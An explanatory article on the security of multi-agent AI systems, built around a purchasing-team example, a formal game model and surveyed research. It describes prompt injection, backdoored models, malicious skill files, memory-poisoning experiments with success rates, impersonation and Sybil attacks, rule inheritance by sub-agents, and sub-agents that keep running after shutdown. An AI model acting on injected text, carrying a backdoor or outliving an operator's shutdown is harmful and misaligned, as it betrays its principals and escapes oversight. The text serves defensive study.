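# The components of multi-agent AI systems and how each changes security

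## What a multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that affect one another by sending messages or changing a shared environment. An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts. Briot and Demazeau, in their *Introduction* to a French textbook on multi-agent systems, date the idea to the late 1970s, when artificial intelligence researchers began to divide problems among cooperating programs instead of using one expert system to solve everything. In most of the systems that now attract attention, each agent combines a large language model (a neural network that produces text) with written instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Teams of these agents write software, trade on markets and arrange meetings between people who each have an AI assistant.

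For security analysis, it helps to divide a multi-agent system into four components: the agents, the environment they share, the messages they exchange, and each agent's capabilities. An attacker can exploit any of these components, and both the damage and the remedy depend on which one is exploited.

For example, a company might use four agents to buy office supplies. The planner talks to the user, such as an employee who needs forty desk chairs. The researcher reads supplier web pages and reports prices. The clerk keeps an order file that lists the supplier, price and bank account for each purchase, and all four agents can read it. The buyer can pay from the company account. The planner is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to others, and the other three agents report back to it. The buyer takes the account number from the order file, not from the planner,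 so the clerk can influence a payment without sending the buyer a message.

### The four components

An agent has instructions, a memory and some way of choosing its next step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose aims it is meant to serve, which here is the company. Two agents may run on the same underlying model, so counting models does not count agents; Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, count participants that can be addressed separately. (They call each participant a "principal", which is not the sense of the word used here.)

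The shared environment is everything that more than one agent can read or change. The purchasing team's shared environment is the order file, the supplier pages and the balance of the company account. A message is content that one agent addresses to another. The system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. The purchasing team has a star topology, with the planner at the centre.

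An agent's capability includes both its ability and its authority. Ability is what the agent is competent to do, such as compare quotations or fill in a form, and authority is what it has permission to do, such as spend the company's money. The researcher may be able to complete a bank transfer but lack the credentials to make one. When one agent hands a task to another, which is called delegation, the second agent may also receive some authority.

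Other writers divide a multi-agent system differently. Ferber's definition in *Les Systèmes Multi Agents* (1995), which *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) still quotes, has six elements: a space; passive objects located in it; agents, which are the active objects; relations among objects; the operations by which agents perceive and manipulate objects; and the laws by which the world responds to an attempted operation. Robots in a warehouse fit this definition. Yves Demazeau proposed four building blocks, which *Requirement Analysis, Architectural Design and Formal Verification* (Akhtar, Ghori and Salamat, 2015) lists as agents, interactions, organisation and environment. The scheme is called "Vowels", after the initials A, E, I and O, and engineers have used it as a design method, for example in *Q-learning optimization in a multi-agents system for image segmentation* (2013).

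Two more recent definitions were written with language models in mind. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen et al., 2024) surveys systems under four aspects: how agents connect to an environment, how designers profile them, how they communicate, and how they acquire capabilities. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) applies the term to any network with at least two autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct channels or by changing a shared environment. Such agents typically vary in autonomy, pursue their own objectives or those of a principal, and can adapt to what others do.

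| Component | Ferber | Demazeau, in Akhtar and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Active objects with goals, resources and a partial view | Agents | Profiling: role, traits, constraints | Independent decision-makers, possibly with private information |
| Shared environment | Space, passive objects, laws | Environment | Interface: sandbox, physical or none | Shared environments that agents modify |
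| Messages | Relations and direct communication | Interactions; organisation in part | Communication: style, structure, content | Direct communication channels |
| Ability | Skills | Inside the agent | Feedback, memory, self-adjustment | Adaptation to change |
| Authority | Operations, in part | Organisation, in part | Constraints in the profile, in part | No separate clause |

The columns largely match on agents, environment and communication, but differ on what else belongs in the list. Demazeau's fourth block is organisation, and Briot and Demazeau define a multi-agent system as "an organised set of agents", with roles, rules for sharing resources and protocols for settling conflicts. For Guo and colleagues, the fourth aspect is a kind of learning. An agent gets feedback from the environment, other agents or people, and then draws on memory, revises its own goals and strategies, or leaves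 the system to generate a new agent for the job. This aspect concerns ability in the sense above, not whether the agent has permission to do what it has learned to do.

The authority row is therefore the thinnest in the table, although it matters most when there is an attacker. This is a minor criticism of Ferber and of Guo and colleagues, who were describing how such systems work rather than how they break. Yang and colleagues, writing for security, treat authority as a separate condition that shapes an attack, and they include in it tool permissions, credentials, budgets and the right to delegate.

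A multi-agent system may not always have an environment. Ferber allowed for a "purely communicating" system in which every object is an agent and the space is empty, so the agents can only talk. Guo and colleagues record the modern equivalent, systems in which several models debate a question until they agree and touch nothing outside the conversation. That description is fair for a designer but probably not for an attacker, since the models still run on servers and pass their words through software. Ferber himself noted that purely communicating agents live among processors, programs and resources, which he called their "context" to distinguish them from the environment proper. Weyns, Parunak and colleagues (2004), in *Environments for Multiagent Systems State-of-the-Art and Research Challenges*, found that the literature used "environment" for three things: the logical world in which agents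 and objects sit, the software that runs the system, and the hardware underneath. The distinction is worth keeping because an attacker who controls the software can rewrite the logical world.

### From fixed protocols to free text

Designers of older systems mostly decided in advance what agents could say to one another. Ferber's book models conversations as finite-state automata and Petri nets, which are formal diagrams of which kinds of message may follow others. It also covers KQML, a language in which each message carries a label for its type, such as a question or an assertion. A program receiving messages under a scheme like this can reject any that do not fit it.

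Language models made the prior agreement unnecessary, because one agent can write a request in plain English and another can act on it, even if nobody foresaw that request. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard free-form communication as one of the things that distinguish modern multi-agent systems from traditional distributed ones, and as both essential to the agents' generality and a source of new threats. Free text has no grammar of permitted messages to check against, and it mixes instructions with data. A filter that checks only the format can't distinguish a chair's price from a sentence telling the receiving agent to change the order. Newer standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent framework, restore some structure to the exchange, but a field in a well-formed message can still contain free text.

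### A formal model

The components fit a standard model from game theory, the partially observable stochastic game. "Stochastic" means that the same actions can have different results by chance, and "partially observable" means that no agent need see the whole situation. The game is a tuple

$$G = \langle N, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \{R_i\} \rangle$$

with the following parts.

- $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents. The purchasing team has $n = 4$.
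- $S$ is the set of states. One state $s$ describes everything relevant at a given moment: each line of the order file, the text of the supplier pages, the bank balance, and any message that an agent has sent and its recipient has not yet read.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. Making a payment belongs to the buyer's set and to nobody else's. The actions that all agents take in one step form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, in which doing nothing counts as an action.
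- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the present state is $s$ and the agents take joint action $a$. A payment that usually clears and occasionally bounces has two possible next states.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability that the agents receive the observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
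- $R_i(s, a)$ is the reward of agent $i$, a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. If all the $R_i$ are identical the team is fully cooperative; if they differ, agents may have reason to work against each other.

The game also needs a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states. Each agent has a policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which is the probability that it chooses action $a_i$ given the history $h_i$ of everything it has observed and done. A good policy gives the agent a high expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$, over the steps $t$ of the game.

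The four components correspond to parts of the model. An agent is a policy and a reward. The shared environment is the part of the state that more than one agent can observe or change, and the transition function that governs it. A message is an action by one agent that becomes part of another agent's observation. Authority is the set $A_i$, and ability is how well the policy $\pi_i$ chooses actions from that set.

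Suppose the researcher opens a supplier's page. This action leaves the page unchanged, and the researcher's next observation contains the page's text. The researcher then sends the planner a price. This second action changes the state by placing a message in the planner's inbox, and the observation function delivers the message to the planner. The planner's history contains only the researcher's account of the page, not the page itself, so if that account is wrong, the planner's own observations may not reveal the error.

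Much of this machinery is older than language models. Weyns and colleagues reproduce a simple program by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. The program gives each agent a percept, collects an action from each, updates the state and repeats. Weyns and colleagues also describe Ferber's distinction between an influence, an agent's attempt to change the world, and the reaction, the change the environment produces after combining all the agents' attempts with its own laws. Neither account includes rewards, but the idea of an influence is useful for security. For example, the bank's software can refuse a payment that the buyer attempts.

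The model fits real systems poorly in some respects. A language model working on a chair order has no numerical reward, so $R_i$ has to stand for what the principal wants, which may be vague. The set $N$ is fixed, whereas some real systems create new agents as they run. Listing every agent that might ever exist and leaving most of them idle is a correct but clumsy fix. The tuple also lacks a definition of security. One can add a definition by marking some states as bad, such as every state in which money has gone to an account the company did not approve, and requiring the chance of reaching one to stay below some limit. Secrecy fits this form less well, since it depends on what somebody can infer from their observations and not just on which state the system is in.

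### What an attack changes

An attack on a running system changes at least one of four things: an agent's policy, the shared state, what an agent observes from other agents, or the actions it can take.

If someone edits the buyer's standing instructions or replaces its model with a doctored one, the buyer has a new policy and will respond differently to the same history. If someone changes an account number in the order file, the shared state is wrong but every policy is intact, so the buyer works as designed and pays a stranger. If someone forges a message from the clerk saying that the user has approved the order, the file is unchanged but one of the planner's observations is false. An administrator who gives the researcher the payment credentials enlarges its set of actions. This may do no immediate harm, but a mistake by the researcher, which reads strangers' web pages, can now cost money.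 Losing an action can also cause problems. If the clerk can no longer write to the file, purchasing stops.

These changes tend to come in chains. A supplier who plants an instruction on a web page changes the state; the researcher observes the text, acts on it, and sends the planner something misleading. It is tempting to say that the page has changed the researcher's policy, but in the strict sense it has not. The function $\pi_i$ is the same as before and has met a history that its designers did not plan for. This matters when it comes to repairs. Removing the page and restarting the researcher with an empty memory undoes the damage to that agent, whereas edited instructions would survive the restart. (Any false price that has already reached the order file survives it too.)

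### The vocabulary of security

Computer security has three main goals. Confidentiality, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put it, means that only authorised parties can see information; integrity means that nobody can alter or corrupt data without detection; and availability means that legitimate users can reach systems and information when they need them. The purchasing team loses confidentiality if a supplier learns the maximum the company would pay, integrity if an account number changes unnoticed, and availability if the order file locks up.

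Confidential information can leak here even without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a common case in which an agent with access to sensitive material reveals it in a summary to an agent without access. For example, the planner might tell the researcher to look for chairs "well under our limit of 200 euros each", and the researcher might type that figure into a supplier's enquiry form, even though neither agent opened a file it was not allowed to open.

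A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. The clearest one in the example is between the supplier's web page and the researcher, because the supplier writes the page and wants the sale. A less obvious one is between the researcher and the planner. Both belong to the same company, but much of what the researcher reports comes from suppliers, so a planner that fully trusts the researcher also trusts the suppliers.

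Least privilege is the principle that each party should have only the access its task requires. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. In the formal model, it means keeping each $A_i$ as small as the work allows, which is why the purchasing team has a separate buyer. The principle doesn't govern how an agent uses the access it does need, so a buyer that can only make payments can still pay the wrong person.

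Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. In a direct injection, the user types the text, typically an instruction to disregard earlier rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working, such as a document or a web page. The distinction is a little less clear in a multi-agent system, because a message from another agent may carry text that came from a user, a web page or both, and the agent that receives it may have no record of which.

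### Four places to attack from

A threat model states what needs protection, who might attack it and what they can do. For multi-agent systems, Yang and colleagues ask that it specify the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as the party and the property being protected. They distinguish four attacker positions.

An external attacker controls content or services outside the system. For the purchasing team, this is a supplier or anyone who can post a review on a supplier's page. The attacker has no account with the company and may not know the team exists.

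A user-level attacker attacks through the interface meant for authorised users. For example, an employee who is allowed to ask the planner for chairs could try to get it to order a television for their home. The planner's job is to follow users' requests, so it cannot ignore what they type and has to distinguish requests it should grant from those it should refuse.

A member attacker controls one or more of the system's agents. Someone might have tampered with the researcher agent, for example, or the company might let a supplier's own sales agent join the conversation to negotiate a price. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that when several members are compromised, security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls them all.

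An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents all rely on, such as the store that holds the order file, the software that routes messages, the coordinator or the monitoring system. This is often the strongest position for an attacker. Whoever runs the message router may be able to read, delay, drop or rewrite what the planner and the buyer send each other, and neither agent has an independent way to check. A coordinator can be both an agent and infrastructure, so control of the planner could count under either heading.

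Attackers in the same position can do different amounts of harm. Yang and colleagues point out that they may differ in whether they can alter messages, shared state, membership, tools or delegated authority. One supplier may have a page that the researcher reads once a year, while another may run the price feed that the clerk copies into the order file every morning. Both are outsiders, but the second can influence, every day, the file the buyer uses to make payments. An attacker's position can also change. If the company adds the second supplier's sales agent to the team, an outsider becomes a member, and a threat model written before then no longer describes the system.

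## Agents and how they are compromised

A supplier's sales agent that joins the purchasing team is a new participant, while a second web page from the same supplier is not. The difference rests on what an agent is. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, define one as a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it works without people directly intervening, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
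- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there.
- **Initiative** (their word is "pro-activeness"): it pursues goals and does not simply respond to events.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language.

The researcher in the purchasing team has all four. It chooses which supplier pages to open, notices when a price changes, looks for another chair when the first is out of stock, and reports to the planner. These abilities also help an attacker, because nobody approves each page before the researcher opens it, the text on a page can change what it does next, and the planner acts on its reports.

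Wooldridge and Jennings also mention two assumptions that some theorists add. Veracity means that an agent will not knowingly pass on false information, and benevolence means that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask. A security analysis has to drop both. A supplier's sales agent has goals that conflict with a buyer's even if nobody has tampered with it, and an agent that always tries to do what others ask will also try to obey a stranger.

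A language-model agent gets its autonomy and initiative from a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. They do not count a system without it as an agent. The model plans, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

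### The parts of an agent

An attacker can go after five parts of such an agent.

- The weights are the numbers inside the neural network, which training sets.
- The instructions are the standing text that the software places before the model, such as its role, its rules and procedures for particular tasks.
- Private memory is what the agent keeps from earlier steps and other agents do not read. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish the active conversation, an external store that the software searches for relevant entries, and files of notes that persist between sessions.
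- The tools are the functions through which the agent acts.
- Identity is the name, address or credential by which others recognise the agent and attribute actions to it.

In the formal model, the weights and instructions make up the policy $\pi_i$, memory determines how much of the history $h_i$ still reaches the model, and the tools supply the actions in $A_i$. Identity is the subscript $i$. It is given in the game, as if everyone always knew which agent had acted, but a real system has to establish it.

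### Where one agent ends and another begins

Three cases test the criterion of Yang and colleagues that participants must be separately addressable and able to affect one another.

A single model can draft an order and then reread the draft for mistakes in the same context (the text it is currently working from). Designers often describe this as a planner and a critic, but Yang and colleagues count it as one agent as long as every step stays inside that context. This is the right way to count for security, because the critic still reads any malicious sentence that misled the planner, so there is no trust boundary between the two. The critic would become a second agent if it ran in a separate process with its own instructions and inbox.

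Two agents that run the same weights are still separate agents because, as Reid and colleagues note, each instance has its own context. One agent's memory may be poisoned while the other's is clean.

A sub-agent created for one call is harder to classify. If the researcher creates a helper that reads one supplier's page, returns a price and disappears, the helper meets Yang and colleagues' test while it exists, because the researcher can address it and its answer affects the researcher. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, the helper is an agent if it runs in a loop, following links and deciding when it has seen enough, but it is closer to a tool if it only answers a single request for a summary. The label makes little difference to an attacker whose text reaches the researcher either way, but it matters more to the operator, who has to know how many identities to issue and how many processes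 to stop in an emergency.

### Altered weights and changed instructions

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. If $\tilde{\pi}_i$ is the policy with the backdoor, an ideal one satisfies

$$\tilde{\pi}_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \quad \text{for every history } h_i \text{ without the trigger.}$$

No amount of testing on ordinary tasks will then reveal the backdoor. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attack on a team that picks its members while it runs. An attacker uploads a useful-looking model to a public repository, an orchestrator selects it for a job, and the model leaks data or sabotages the work once the trigger appears. Attackers have already tried to plant backdoored models on Hugging Face,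 a large repository of this kind, and according to the paper, scanners miss some malicious models and flag harmless ones. Backdoors are older than language-model agents; *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to research on adversarial machine learning in the 2010s.

Instructions are easier to alter because they are plain text. Many agent frameworks load "skill" files, which describe how to do a task, and users can install files that strangers have published. Cai and colleagues compare the marketplaces for these files to software package registries, where one malicious package can reach everyone who installs it. Unlike an indirect prompt injection, which works when the model mistakes data for an instruction, a malicious skill file is already where instructions belong. Teaching the model to ignore commands in web pages would therefore probably not help.

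If someone alters the preset prompt for a type of worker, every worker that starts from that prompt has the same fault, including those created after the operator shuts down the first one.

### Poisoned private memory

Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false or malicious content into an agent's memory, where it later influences the agent. It differs from tampering with the order file because only one agent reads the poisoned memory, while several read the order file.

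For example, a supplier might hide a sentence in a product page to the effect that the company prefers its invoices. The researcher reads the page, and at the end of the session its memory software condenses what happened into a few entries. One of them now records a preference of the company's, with no mention of the supplier. A month later the researcher looks for desks, the software retrieves the entry as relevant, and the supplier gets a favourable report. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide an attack of this kind into three steps, all of which have to succeed:

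$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps in five open-source memory systems. The researchers combined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into long runs. Each task was a separate session with a fresh context, so only memory and the state of the simulated environment carried over. The main experiment used 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions, with a GPT-5.6 model as the agent. In each run, the researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. They then repeated the experiment with malicious text that another model had improved over several rounds of trial and feedback.

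| Memory system | What it stores | Poison written (% of runs) | Poison retrieved (% of later tasks) | Attacker succeeds later (% of runs) | The same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99 | 90 | 46 | 71 |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 98 | 86 | 39 | 67 |
| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 98 | 33 | 25 | 30 |
| Letta | Hierarchical memory | 99 | 65 | 17 | 51 |
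| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61 | 57 | 15 | 40 |

None of the five systems stopped the attack, but they weakened it at different points. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often left the poison out. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its search returns short statements of relations, and in one run that the researchers inspected, those statements omitted the malicious text. With Letta, the improved text mainly made the agent more likely to act on the poison. Letta retrieved the poison in 72 per cent of later tasks, up from 65 per cent, and the agent acted on it in 64 per cent of those tasks, up from 24 per cent.

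With the improved text, the agent using Graphiti carried out the attacker's goal in 4 per cent of runs during the session in which it read the text, but in 9 per cent of all later tasks, so watching only that first session can be misleading. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because agents that had acted on the poison sometimes wrote it into memory again. In about 40 per cent of the tasks where A-MEM retrieved the unimproved text, the results included these later entries.

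The figures in the table probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been working for months, because memory was empty when those runs began. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations and mixed the types of task, the attacker succeeded in at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs, because a long run gives the attacker many chances.

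Models also differ in how easily they are compromised. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 cases where the false memory concerned actions such as using a tool. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack, from document to altered conversation, succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of tests, depending on the model.

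Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because papers define success differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the malicious instruction is in memory, and measures its effect on behaviour separately. By roughly that standard, the attacks in the table succeeded in 61 to 99 per cent of runs with the original text, rather than 15 to 46 per cent.

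These experiments mostly tested agents working alone. *MemPoison* (2026) comes closest to testing a team. It compared the routes by which poison reached the memories of ten agents. Memory entries from other agents or from tool results corrupted behaviour more often than entries from users, and an agent in a team gets much of its information from those two sources.

### Stolen and invented identities

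An attacker can impersonate an agent without changing its policy or memory. Someone who steals the clerk's credential can write to the order file, because the other software can't tell the thief from the clerk. Ko and colleagues describe a version that exploits roles, in which an attacker poses as a manager agent and gives orders to the workers. The impostor needs no technical skill beyond getting the workers to accept the role.

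Reid and colleagues warn about agents that act through one shared service account. If four purchasing agents share an account, a thief who steals its credential gets the access of all four, and no one can tell from the log which agent made a payment. They recommend giving each running instance its own identifier, because two copies of the same agent can do different things.

The attacker can also impersonate the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent waited for a click before it started one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click and get the genuine agent to read the user's email, documents and calendar.

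A Sybil attack uses invented identities. One party poses as many, so that it gets many votes, many reviews or many places in a queue. Suppose the planner asks rating agents on an open marketplace about a chair supplier and follows the majority. If there are $n$ honest agents and the supplier registers $k$ of its own, the supplier controls a share

$$\frac{k}{n + k}$$

of the votes. With ten honest agents, eleven registrations are enough. Each of the ten can be perfectly secure, because the attack is on the count and not on any of them.

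Language models make the attack easier, since one program can give every false participant its own style and plausible reasons. The attack also undermines guarantees such as "the group decides correctly if fewer than a third of its members are malicious". Yang and colleagues point out that such a claim is incomplete until the system defines who counts as a member. The problem is worse where agents can create other agents, since a malicious member may be able to create more malicious members without registering anyone.

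### Why copies of one model fail together

An honest operator can accidentally create a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the company runs three price checkers and pays only if all three approve, and a misleading supplier page fools each checker with probability 0.2. If the checkers fail independently, the page fools all three with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. If they are copies that always fail on the same pages, the probability is still 0.2, so the second and third checkers add no protection.

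Copies of the same model can behave differently because they may have different instructions or have read different things, and because models usually choose their words with some randomness. But they share whatever weaknesses training left in the weights, so an attacker who finds a text that works on one copy has good reason to try it on the rest. Yang and colleagues note that a shared prompt, search tool or source of evidence can also make agents depend on one another in this way, even when their models differ.

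Using models from several vendors helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that malicious text they had refined against one model worked on three others. However, the wide gap that Pulipaka and colleagues found between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that, for some attacks, a mixed team would include at least one resistant member. The team's protection would then depend on whether that member can stop the others.

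### What a new agent inherits

Copies share weights, but a child agent may share much more with the parent agent that created it. In Cai and colleagues' model, a child may receive all, a selected part, or none of its parent's memory. They found that a child in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, received its parent's instruction files, tool configuration and chat history. It could also fall back on the parent's login profiles, and so act under the parent's identity.

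In one of their tests, they told the main agent to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and never mentioned the rule to the sub-agent. After changing the file, they sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn". It opened the file and reported the new contents, so it had inherited the rule and was not just repeating an old answer.

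A malicious rule would travel the same way. Let $m(a)$ be the memory of parent $a$, and let $a$ create child $b$ at time $t_0$. With full copying,

$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0},$$

where the bar means "as it stood at that time". Any poison in the parent's memory at $t_0$ is now in the child's, and reaches the grandchildren if the child creates agents by full copying too. If the operator finds the poison later and removes it from the parent, the child still has it. A correction has the same difficulty: a user who withdraws an instruction after $t_0$ has withdrawn it only from the parent.

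Cai and colleagues repeated their attacks with models from five other vendors, and all of them were vulnerable, which supports their view that the fault lies in the framework rather than the model. The tests were demonstrations without success rates, and the researchers planted the rule themselves, so the results show that inheritance happens but not how often an outsider could exploit it. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, are less exposed because they start each child from a prompt written for its role, and poisoned content passes to the child only if the parent includes it. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features, not to a deliberate security policy, so a later version could lose the protection.

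Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after an operator has shut down the agent that created them. If a research agent has started twenty helpers, stopping it may leave all twenty running, with nothing collecting their results and perhaps with valid credentials.

### Closed, cross-organisation and open membership

Who runs a multi-agent system affects how hard it is to tell which agents belong to it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority.

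In a closed system like the purchasing team, the company decides which agents to admit, chooses their models, writes their instructions and can issue every identity. The typical failures are the shared accounts and forgotten sub-agents described above. In the view of Reid and colleagues, the technology for linking each agent to an accountable owner is mature. Membership still changes whenever an agent creates another, so a list of agents may soon be out of date.

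When several organisations take part, no single one can inspect everything. The company might let its buyer agent negotiate with a supplier's sales agent under a standing contract. The contract can specify liability and message formats, but the company can't see the other agent's weights, instructions or memory, and each side keeps its own logs. The company may not even know that both agents run on the same model. Verifying identity now requires an authority that both sides accept. Ko and colleagues argue that without one, agents cannot readily verify each other's credentials, which makes impersonation possible. The company also has less control over which agent it admits, because it approves the supplier as a business, while the supplier chooses the agent and may replace it the next day.

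In an open environment, there isn't even a contract. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that browses the web for the best price on materials and meets a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, with no way to verify who is behind it. Sybil attacks are easiest here because anyone can join. Excluding a bad participant achieves little if it can return under a new name. Even a stable identity shows only that today's agent has the same name as yesterday's, not that it is honest or still has the same instructions.

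A system can move from one setting to another without anyone deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues warn that software built to deal with human customers or suppliers acquires an outside agent as soon as one of those people starts using one. For example, the purchasing team's researcher sends questions through a supplier's enquiry form. If an agent replaces the supplier's employee who answers them, the form looks the same, but the researcher is now exchanging text with a participant that its own company never admitted to the system and cannot identify.

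## The shared environment and how it is poisoned

The shared environment includes the supplier's enquiry form, its web pages, and the order file from which the buyer takes account numbers. Anyone who can change that file, or what the clerk copies into it, can redirect a payment.

### What kind of environment it is

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig sort environments by seven properties.

| Property | What it asks | The purchasing team |
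|---|---|---|
| Fully or partially observable | Do the agent's sensors show it the complete state? | Partially: no agent sees the supplier's real stock or bank records |
| Single-agent or multi-agent | Do other agents act here too? | Multi-agent |
| Deterministic or nondeterministic | Do the present state and the agents' actions fix the next state? | Nondeterministic: a payment may bounce |
| Episodic or sequential | Can a decision now affect later ones? | Sequential: today's order line guides tomorrow's payment |
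| Static or dynamic | Can things change while the agent is deliberating? | Dynamic: suppliers edit their pages at any time |
| Discrete or continuous | Do states, time and observations come in separate steps? | Discrete |
| Known or unknown | Does the agent know what its actions lead to, or at least the odds? | Largely unknown: suppliers may react in ways nobody predicted |

Russell and Norvig describe the hardest environment as partially observable, multi-agent, nondeterministic, sequential, dynamic, continuous and unknown. The purchasing team's environment has all of these properties except continuity. They meant hard for the designer, but several of these properties also help an attacker. The buyer can't see the supplier's bank records, so it can't tell a true account number from a false one. Because pages can change at any time, a supplier can show an accurate page to a checker in the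 morning and a false one to the researcher in the afternoon. And because the environment is sequential, one poisoned page can spoil many later tasks, whereas in an episodic environment it would cause only one bad answer.

*Multi-Agent Oriented Programming* (2023), a set of teaching slides from AI4Industry, treats the environment as part of a multi-agent system, whereas someone building a single agent can treat it as the world outside the system. The slides cite *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Omicini and Odell, 2006), which defines the environment as the part that gives agents the conditions they need to exist and mediates their interactions and their access to resources. According to the paper, designers usually left the environment implicit, so the agents had to do any job that the infrastructure did not, and often became more complicated than they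 needed to be.

Weyns, Omicini and Odell distinguish three levels of support an environment can give. At the basic level, the clerk would edit the order file directly. At the abstraction level, it would call a function such as "add order", and software would handle the file's format. At the interaction-mediation level, the software would also enforce rules about who may do what. It might let the clerk add a line but block changes to a supplier's bank account. Such a rule is valuable for security because the software would still block the change if an attacker fooled the clerk into attempting it.

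An environment can also change without any agent acting. The paper quotes Parunak's definition of an environment as a state and a process that can alter that state. The price feed that supplies the order file every morning is one such process.

This engineering definition also covers the software that carries messages. For security, it helps to treat the messages separately, because planting text in a file gives an attacker different opportunities from forging a message.

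### Coordination through traces

A blackboard is a shared store where programs cooperate by posting partial results for others to read and build on. Weyns, Omicini and Odell describe this communication as indirect and anonymous. Linda, an early system of a related type, let agents put records into a shared space, where other agents could find them by their content and remove them. Anonymity lets a designer replace one program without updating the others, but it also means that a program reading an entry cannot judge it by who wrote it.

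Groups of language-model agents now use forums in much the same way. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Agents working independently found 21 flaws and generated 6.5 million tokens.

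The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Inside those directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so the shared forum did not clearly make the search more efficient. But it did make the search broader. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

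Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in the environment. Ants do this with scent: an ant that finds food marks its path, and other ants follow the mark and strengthen it. Software agents can do the same with digital pheromones, which are numbers attached to places in a shared map. Weyns, Omicini and Odell describe how these numbers build up as agents add to them, spread to neighbouring places and evaporate over time. Leaving out the spreading, the strength $\tau$ of a pheromone at one place follows

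$$\tau_{t+1} = (1 - \rho)\,\tau_t + d_t,$$

where $\rho$ is the share that evaporates at each step and $d_t$ is what agents add. If someone makes a single false deposit, the fraction that remains after $k$ steps is $(1-\rho)^k$. With $\rho = 0.1$, less than a tenth is left after 22 steps.

Evaporation removes false information even if nobody has recognised it as false. It also removes true information that agents do not renew, and a high $\rho$ removes it sooner. A false trail can survive if agents keep following and marking it, because a constant deposit $d$ keeps its strength at $d/\rho$. An ordinary file or database has no evaporation ($\rho = 0$), so a false entry stays at full strength until somebody changes it.

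### Telling shared state from messages and memory

The same sentence can appear in a message, an agent's private memory or the shared environment. These differ in whether the sentence is addressed to a recipient, who can write it, and how long it lasts.

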